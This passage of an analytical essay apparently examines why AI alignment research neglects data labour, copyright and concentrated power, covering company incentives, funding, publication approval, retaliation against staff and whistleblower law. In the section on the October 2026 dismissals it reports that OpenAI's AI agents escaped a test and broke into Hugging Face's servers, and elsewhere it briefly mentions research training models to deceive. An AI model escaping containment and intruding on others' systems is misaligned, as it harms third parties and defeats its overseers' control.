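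But this pattern doesn't hold in the areas where company employees might be expected to be most careful. Companies and universities wrote about disclosure and audits at nearly the same rate, although audits can embarrass a developer. Copyright was slightly more common in company papers, at a time when model developers faced nearly thirty copyright lawsuits. That difference means nothing with only five papers, and some of them may concern labels for AI-made images rather than payment for authors. Still, these counts show no sign that university researchers are taking up topics company researchers avoid.

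Copyright is also the topic in the study closest to any of the three critiques. The study has no category for data work or concentration of power, and its search terms for safety research include nothing about labour or pay. A paper on the wages of Kenyan labellers could have been included only if its abstract mentioned something like ethics or accountability. The comparison is therefore evidence about awkward topics in general, and applying it to data work is an inference.

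Universities are also an imperfect control group, because company money and jobs may influence their researchers too. Whether this influence is plausible depends on how companies affect the choice of topics in practice.

### Problems that improve the product

The clearest link between a company's interests and its alignment research is that some safety techniques also improve its products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one of the papers (39%) were about improving human feedback, and 19 were about interpretability. The data are now more than two years old, but they cover the period when RLHF became a standard part of commercial chatbots.

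Delaney and colleagues then asked how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps with all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult users or help them commit crimes, and much better at working out what they want. Researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique, but a company that cared only about sales would also have good reason to pay for it.

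Companies have much less to gain from research on "model organisms", in which researchers train a small model to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the fault and test remedies, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. Only one of the 80 papers did this. Such work can alarm the public and give regulators evidence for new rules. It may also create a legal risk, since a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had shown how its products could fail.

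Companies don't always follow these incentives. Interpretability brings only indirect commercial benefits, and Anthropic, which wrote most of the papers on it, may have pursued it because of its values and history. Anthropic researchers also pioneered the work on model organisms. Delaney and colleagues reasoned about the incentives without using interviews or internal documents, so their analysis shows which research companies have an incentive to do, but not why anyone chose a project.

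Some of the topics with weak commercial appeal are also rare outside the companies. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences, only five were mainly about model organisms and nine about control, the prevention of harm from a model that its developers don't trust. Conference counts understate this work because much of it appears as preprints and reports, but company incentives can't easily explain why university researchers submitted so little.

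Delaney and colleagues counted only research on large-scale accidents and misuse, which excluded data work, but their three questions also apply to it. A paper on labellers' distress could damage the reputation of the company that commissioned the labels, and it could help the workers' lawyers or support stricter labour rules. It would make the model more useful only if better conditions led to better labels. A company therefore has a reason to study errors in its ratings but little reason to study the raters' pay. The same is true of a paper arguing that the company has too much power, which would not improve the product.

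### Hiring

Companies can also influence what people research before hiring them. They pay far more than universities, so students who hope for a job may choose problems that company teams work on. When those students become supervisors, they may pass the same problems on to their own students, so other topics can disappear without anyone forbidding them.

There is good evidence that AI companies pay some researchers very highly and that academics move to industry. Fortune (2025) reported that some OpenAI researchers can earn more than $10 million a year, and Google DeepMind was reportedly using agreements that kept some staff from joining rivals for six to twelve months. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) cites a count of 180 academics who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch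 and Ruas, 2025) summarises earlier research which found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

These figures cover AI research in general, and the largest salaries go to a few stars, so the figures may not be typical of alignment staff. Many people who link parts of the safety network have changed jobs, which suggests that researchers in this field also move between universities and companies. But the figures provide no evidence about research topics. They don't show that any student gave up a project on data work to become more employable, and they don't rule out a selection effect that leaves company teams with few people inclined to raise the subject.

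### Access to data and models

AI safety researchers outside a company depend on it for much of what they need to study its products. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies have full records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents, the data used in later stages of training and the results of internal tests. Universities can sometimes get access through partnerships, but the company typically limits what they see and requires approval before they publish. The companies have an economic reason to restrict access, because detailed records can reveal bias or privacy leaks that might lead to a lawsuit.

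Computing power is a further constraint. Ahmed and Wahed analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to see what changed after 2012, when an image recognition contest showed how well neural networks performed when trained on graphics chips. They used conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened without this breakthrough. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. The cost of equipment changed who could take part in AI research, which may indirectly have changed its topics.

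However, restricted access explains the neglect of some of the three critiques better than others. Finding out whose writing went into a model requires information about the training data, which companies increasingly withhold. A study of labellers' pay needs no access to a model and almost no computing power. Perrigo worked from payslips and interviews, and a university researcher could do the same, although non-disclosure agreements make it harder for workers to talk. In this respect, data work should be one of the easiest subjects to study for an alignment researcher without company connections.

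Access could still matter if researchers feared losing it. Social media researchers have clear grounds for this fear. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how Facebook made legal threats against a New York University project that collected data on political advertising without the company's permission. X told some researchers to delete the data they had gathered or pay $42,000 a month. The paper argues that researchers who rely on a platform's data may become less willing to publish work the platform dislikes. An alignment researcher who relies on early access to an unreleased model is in a similar position, but this is an analogy. The paper gives no case of an AI company withdrawing a model from an alignment researcher over criticism.

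### Approval before publication

A company can hold back unwelcome findings by refusing its researchers permission to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that scientists in the technology industry generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval for their papers. They give the example of four Meta employees who told the US Congress that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual-reality products. The employees also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

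Advice of that kind is especially hard for outsiders to detect because it leaves no suppressed paper to leak. A similar conversation about labellers' mental health could stop a project from starting. The best-known dispute over a paper in AI itself was between Google and the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. It concerned criticism of large language models and ended with Gebru's departure.

The evidence is thinner for alignment teams. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke mentions that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, and Finke gives no details of the papers concerned. Finke's main analysis used a language model to sort 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind by title. The share about safety fell at Anthropic and rose somewhat at the other two.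 A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website, which Finke had not included, so the fall may not be real.

Another reader argued that companies rarely publish research that would help a rival improve its best models, but often share commercially useful safety work. If so, approval mostly protects trade secrets. Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's published papers between 2023 and 2024, and also suggest competition as a possible reason. Delaney and colleagues add that some safety results could help attackers or foreign governments, and that researchers may not want the trouble of writing a paper.

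None of those reasons would justify blocking a paper on wages in Nairobi. A company that blocked one would be protecting its reputation or its position in court. The accounts of alignment teams don't include such a case, though one may have occurred. But if nobody on an alignment team has ever proposed a paper of this kind, companies have had none to block, and the reason for the neglect must come before the approval stage.

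### Company money in universities

Companies can influence university research without asking anyone to change a finding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the process "industrial selection". A field starts with researchers who have different views and methods. A company funds those whose approach happens to suit it, and leaves them free to work as they like. With more money, they publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else. Eventually their approach dominates the field, even though every researcher has been honest.

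This has happened in medicine. Drug companies supported heart researchers whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and that support often helped those researchers become prominent. Companies have also paid for sound research that draws attention away from their products. Coca-Cola, for example, funded work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. One could argue that funding alignment research on how models behave similarly draws attention away from how companies behave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't make that claim, and their evidence on technology firms comes mainly from social media, where company-backed studies have tended to focus on what users do rather than on how platforms work.

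Gnewuch and Ruas checked the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 to measure how often companies fund AI research. About 10% of the papers acknowledged company funding, 51% listed only public or non-profit funders, and the rest listed none. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those that listed none. Company-funded papers thus had disproportionate influence, although companies may be good at choosing researchers whose work would have been popular anyway.

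The study's title also refers to "greater insularity" in company-funded research, but the results are weaker than the title suggests. Company-funded papers cited one another at a rate about two percentage points higher than papers with other kinds of funding cited them. Publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each cited their own group even more disproportionately. Company-funded papers also cited a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. If company money narrows AI research, these differences are too small to explain why a whole topic is nearly absent.

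Acknowledgements can miss much of the support that companies give. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research website named more than a thousand people who had received its funding or fellowships, while only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledged its support. Free use of models or computing power may not be acknowledged at all. The figures from Gnewuch and Ruas also stop in 2022, before most of the growth in safety research, and do not include separate numbers for alignment. Industrial selection in alignment research is therefore a possibility inferred from other fields, and philanthropic grants may have had a similar effect there without company involvement.

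Research on AI ethics offers indirect evidence of whether companies influence research topics. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on ethical and societal questions in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Ethics researchers have nevertheless published thousands of papers on bias, so such ties do not stop people from criticising AI products. They write far less about data work, as one would expect if company money discouraged criticism of the company more than criticism of the model. But computer scientists can also measure bias without leaving the office, which could produce the same imbalance without any company money.

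## What does it cost employees to criticise their company?

Employees of AI companies have lost their jobs, or risked losing millions of dollars, in disputes over many kinds of criticism, including warnings about catastrophe. None of the best-known disputes began with a complaint about data workers. Companies show little sign of punishing employees more harshly for the three critiques than for other criticism. But even if all criticism carries the same risk, employees can be more reluctant to voice some critiques than others, because people will risk more for a cause they consider more important.

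### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The parrots are language models, which they described as stringing words together by probability without understanding them. They objected that training ever larger models used a lot of energy, that only rich organisations could afford it, and that text scraped from the internet overrepresented people who already had power. They also argued that poor communities would bear much of the environmental harm and get little of the benefit. This resembles the complaint about data colonialism, but they wrote very little about the people who label data.

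Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked to know who had objected and why, among other conditions, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation immediately. Gebru called this a dismissal. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had reached the company's reviewers only a day before the deadline and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at equally short notice.

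Mitchell then searched old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that Mitchell had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell had spoken out about discrimination and Gebru's removal, and supporters saw the firing as retaliation.

The paper started the dispute, but Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised its diversity efforts, and Mitchell's case was mainly about the handling of documents. Nobody can tell from these events what Google would have done about the paper alone.

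### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars (summary reproduced in Willison, 2024).

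Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who feared that OpenAI would handle very powerful AI irresponsibly, left without signing the clause against criticising the company. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). His concern was catastrophic risk, but the clause covered criticism of any kind, so a former employee who wanted to talk about the Kenyan labellers would have faced the same threat.

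OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never used the provision and that he hadn't known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Piper then found his signature on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It also dropped the clause from its exit papers and apologised for the distress (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It released former employees from their promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", so those whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them may still be bound.

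A threat to cancel equity can silence employees even if the company never carries it out. An employee with $2 million in equity who sees a 5% chance of losing it by giving a critical interview would face an expected cost of $100,000. If everyone in that position keeps quiet, the company never has to cancel any equity, so OpenAI's assurance that it never did doesn't show how many people the clause silenced.

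### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault.

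The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction, but did not include data work. Fear of losing equity is a poor explanation for the omission, because six of the eight former employees signed under their own names and OpenAI had just withdrawn its threat to their equity. The signatories may have thought data work less urgent, or outside the subject of the letter.

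The signatures are slight evidence of fear. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, while six of the eight former employees gave theirs. Thirteen people who chose to sign a letter about retaliation are not a representative sample, but the difference is what one would expect if speaking openly were riskier for current employees.

OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and it set up a hotline for anonymous concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* A hotline is more useful to an employee who wants managers to fix a danger than to a researcher who wants to publish an argument.

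### Departures over economic research

Some employees have left because of limits on what they could publish, without any public threat or dismissal. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing unfavourable findings on AI's economic effects, such as how many jobs it might replace. The report linked at least two departures to the conflict, according to Gizmodo's summary, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of those who left was the economist Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In a farewell message, he told colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

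OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a different view in a memo that Wired obtained. He argued that a leading AI developer should also build solutions to the problems it raised, though he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. This is a respectable argument for doing more than research, but as a rule for what to publish, it would favour problems the company knows how to solve.

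The findings in this case concerned workers whom AI might replace, a separate labour question from the treatment of people who label data. They came from economists rather than alignment researchers. The case is still relevant because the research was unwelcome for commercial reasons and had nothing to do with catastrophe.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI, had left in October 2024 with a milder complaint. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that it was hard to publish on every important topic. He had helped write the company's publication rules and thought some limits reasonable. He also admitted that working closely with colleagues there had probably biased him, which can happen without any threat and without the person noticing.

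### The dismissals of October 2026

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

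OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not publish details or connect the dismissals with METR. It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

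The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI gave its reason for the dismissal only verbally, and that it was how Korbak communicated with METR, which was part of the job. Wang says the company complained about access to an executive's email, which it had granted for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove when asked. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep giving outside auditors access.

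Neither account can be checked without the evidence behind OpenAI's decision. The letter came after the dismissals, so this is not a clear case of a company punishing public criticism. OpenAI may have been policing contact with outsiders, and the subject was the control of dangerous models, which is central to AI safety. The case should trouble anyone who thinks alignment researchers can speak freely as long as they stick to catastrophic risk.

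Wang concluded more broadly that staff who raise concerns or work with outside safety groups could be next "without being told why". Employees who don't know which rule a colleague broke can't simply avoid breaking it, so they may avoid outside auditors, journalists and awkward papers altogether.

### Which criticism is costly?

The public record doesn't show that critics of labour and data practices fare worse than people who warn of catastrophe, as they should if companies punished the three critiques in particular. Kokotajlo risked a fortune over catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's exit agreement made no exception for that subject. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a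 male employee, which she denies. That dispute involved neither catastrophe nor any of the three critiques.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the same complaint from AI ethics and alignment researchers. Ethics researchers say they have suffered professionally for drawing attention to algorithmic harms, often at companies that later spent heavily on alignment. Alignment researchers say they have been punished socially and professionally for warning about AI in good faith. The paper doesn't measure how often either group is punished, so it can't show which suffers more.

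Warnings of catastrophe sometimes get a friendlier reception than other criticism. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the industry to slow down, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An employee who says much the same as the chief executive has some protection. No head of a frontier company has taken up the pay of outsourced labellers in the same way.

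The closest case to a critique of data-taking is Suchir Balaji's. He had helped collect training data at OpenAI, and after leaving he argued publicly in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law by training on other people's work. OpenAI replied that its use of public data was lawful. There is no public sign that OpenAI punished him, but it could no longer fire him. This one case can't show whether a current employee could have said the same without being punished.

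### Silence without an order

A cost that is the same for every topic can still change which topics people raise. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone could reasonably accept the $100,000 expected loss, as Kokotajlo accepted a larger risk. One who thinks labellers' wages are unfair, but much less important than extinction, probably would not. Under the same exit agreement, only the warning about extinction would reach the public. Employment and the ranking of catastrophe above present harm would then explain the silence better together than either would alone.

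Confidentiality duties also make it harder for employees to criticise their company than to write about the risks of advanced AI. Anyone can argue from public information that advanced AI might escape human control, but a good paper on data work needs facts such as the contract price, the workers' pay and what they had to read. An employee who knows these facts, or knows where training data came from, has probably learned them in confidence. Hilton and colleagues accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, so even their proposed reforms might not have freed an employee to reveal whose writing went into a model.

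Fear of losing access is harder to observe. Staff who leave a company lose early access to its models and computing power. Brundage expected to lose some information about the latest systems. The three researchers dismissed in 2026 worried that OpenAI might use their firing to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what auditors could see. A safety researcher who doesn't fear for their own job might still keep quiet about labellers to protect that kind of cooperation.

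The basic weakness of evidence from known cases is that it omits criticism that never became public. It misses suppressed criticism, as when an employee abandons a paper out of worry about the mortgage, and successful criticism, as when an employee raises a complaint about contractors with a manager and gets it fixed. The record is also mostly about OpenAI, whose disputes journalists follow closely, so it's a poor guide to how Google DeepMind or Anthropic treats its staff.

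An anonymous survey of researchers at several companies could help show whether they have ever dropped a topic for fear of the consequences, and which topic. No such survey of frontier AI companies seems to exist. Without one, the absence of public disputes over data work is hard to interpret.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It covers reports that a company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, there must be a foreseeable risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with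 a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

To get the full protection for reporting a catastrophic risk, an employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the scope of this group unclear, and notes that the law covers only employees whose contracts fall under California law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to directors.

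SB 53's protection depends on who receives a disclosure as well as on its subject. It covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, but it doesn't list journalists, academic conferences or outside evaluators such as METR (text at FindLaw). An alignment researcher who published a paper would therefore get no protection from the law, whether the paper was about data work or extinction.

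The strongest proposal in Congress is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law and there was no threat of catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would also cover contractors. Both measures were still proposals in August. Lau and colleagues report that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September.

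The table shows how these rules apply to four complaints an employee might take to the authorities. It also includes California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected illegal conduct in any industry. Courts have not tested most of these answers.

| Complaint | SB 53 | California's general law | Grassley's bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
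| A model could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes, for covered employees | Only if the company is breaking a law | Yes |
| A contractor in Nairobi underpays or traumatises labellers | No | Probably not, because American law doesn't set Kenyan wages | Probably not |
| The company trained a model on copyrighted work without permission | No | Yes, with reasonable grounds to think it illegal | Yes, if it broke federal law |
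| The company has too much economic or political power | No | Only if the conduct may be illegal, for example under competition law | Only if it is illegal or creates a specific public danger |

Other labour law does little to fill the gap. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States who act together over their working conditions. It protects engineers who complain about their own hours much more clearly than those who complain about a foreign contractor's wages. The newest protections thus favour the kind of warning that alignment researchers were already most likely to give. Because SB 53 took effect only in 2026, these protections can't explain why the field neglected data work earlier, but they do little to make criticism about it safer now.

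## Did philanthropic funders steer the field away from these critiques?

Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety research done outside the companies, and the largest of them ask mainly for work on catastrophic risk. Anyone who wanted to study data work would have found little philanthropic money for it. It is harder to show that grants drew researchers away from the subject, because funders also look for people who already share their priorities.

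### Who pays for the research

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training newcomers and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

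The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers thirteen funders, including Manifund itself. The shares are of the funders' combined totals, about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
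| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | – | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | 6% | $138m | 7% |

These shares are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the totals include policy work as well as alignment. Coefficient's $409 million also includes a general fund for catastrophic risks, but its share would still be 69% using Coefficient's own narrower figure of $351 million.

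The funders also share donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 to give away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn and paid for $29 million of the $63 million that the fund recommended in its main round. Both also back Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders.

Another large source of money, the FTX Future Fund, dissolved in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange of its billionaire backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt. The fund had supported many AI safety projects that year. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the bankruptcy led to clawbacks of the fund's grants, which organisations still remember as they wait for donations from Anthropic's staff.

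Those donations could be enormous. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, discussed them with Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The boom in the title is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments firm Stripe, who expects the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic to create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion, and AI safety would get only part of it. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has already started to give, but by November 2026 it had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

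Governments spend much less. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund worth over £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, two federal research agencies offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Many organisations combine several kinds of funding. The research non-profit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, including a fund that the AI companies' industry body supports (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

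### How grants can narrow a field

The wording of a call for proposals can be enough to keep researchers from proposing work on data labour, so a funder never has to reject it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, asked for projects that help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, it automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A plan for an institute on labellers' working conditions might therefore be rejected before anyone reads it. Tailwind is too recent to explain past neglect, but Coefficient has been interested in catastrophic risk for about a decade.

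*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) adds a more mundane obstacle, which is cost. Earlier grant schemes, such as the Alignment Project and an OpenAI programme of fast grants, mainly supported technical work. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. If every grant is sized for a typical technical project, research on people loses out even when the funder has nothing against it. Cost is less of an obstacle for research on data work, since a study of payslips and interviews can be done for far less.

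Many funders also don't wait for applications. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research, Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals, and Astralis accepts no unsolicited ones, so a researcher with an unusual idea depends on a grantmaker having heard of it. Coefficient has also sped up its grantmaking, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This helps urgent work but leaves fewer people who might object that something is missing.

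Companies can set topics in the same way. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, announced a $5 million fund for safety research in September 2026. The fund's named interests include misalignment, interpretability and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), but not the working conditions of people who produce training data.

Courses and fellowships reach researchers earlier, before most have settled on a subject. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, offers a set of open problems and lists mentoring programmes, institutes, conferences and funders. A mathematician could use it to choose a first problem and apply for a first grant without meeting anyone who studies labour. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation and now also makes grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average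 of about $7,200, and it offers up to $200,000 to people who change careers. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 and has since transferred its own career grants programme to BlueDot. BlueDot can therefore both teach newcomers what the field's problems are and pay them to work on those problems.

Prizes may mostly attract people who already think like the funder. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 entries. In an earlier reply to a question about groupthink, Schukraft had expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview. He also feared that the staff might miss an excellent point if its author wrote in an unfamiliar style.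 They considered outside judges but decided against them. The contest was a sincere attempt to find disagreement, but an essay arguing that the funder should worry about data workers instead would not have answered either of its questions.

Finally, applicants may change their plans to suit what they guess funders want. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the field built its own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. One reader commented that researchers who can't support themselves must shape their plans to suit "someone willing to fund your life". Another called the charge of insularity a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit outside effective altruism and researchers can choose among companies, governments, universities and non-profits. Both may be right, since a researcher can have many possible employers and still find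 that few of them want a paper on wages. But a handful of comments can't show how often applicants change their plans.

### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

The most detailed account of these practices is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024). It examines how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Its aim was "a rich analytical description" of the community, not a measure of how common its practices are.

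Ahmed and colleagues conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI), takes advice from online forums about how to do the most good, and gets a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads forum posts about making those models safer. The student gets a list of problems, colleagues and a career from the same community, and nobody in the story forbids any topic.

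The Future Fund is the main funder in this account, and its rise in 2022 prompted the study. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that the fund had paid for some computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. She said they thought of it as "just a grant" and did not ask what ideology lay behind it. She and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise each other to play down links with effective altruism, she said. She contrasted this with the disclosures that people expect when the tobacco industry pays for research.

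The professors are a weaker example of steering than they first appear, because a free semester might have given them time for work they had long wanted to do rather than drawn them to a new subject. To find out, someone would have to compare their papers from before and after the grant.

The study is also limited because it deliberately leaves out the AI ethics community, so it has no comparison to show whether forums, career advice and prizes narrow AI safety more than similar practices narrow other fields. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. The editors had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. This may have protected good research from hostile reviewers, but it also made the reviewers likely to be sympathetic.

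Ahmed's own account complicates the funding explanation. While working on the paper, she asked her co-authors why the paper would still matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. Instead, the community grew after the Future Fund collapsed. Its interest in catastrophic risk evidently didn't depend on that one funder, though Open Philanthropy and others were still funding the work.

### Funders' ties to AI companies

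Critics also suspect funders of protecting companies they are close to. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the grant after OpenAI staff had reviewed the text. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI.

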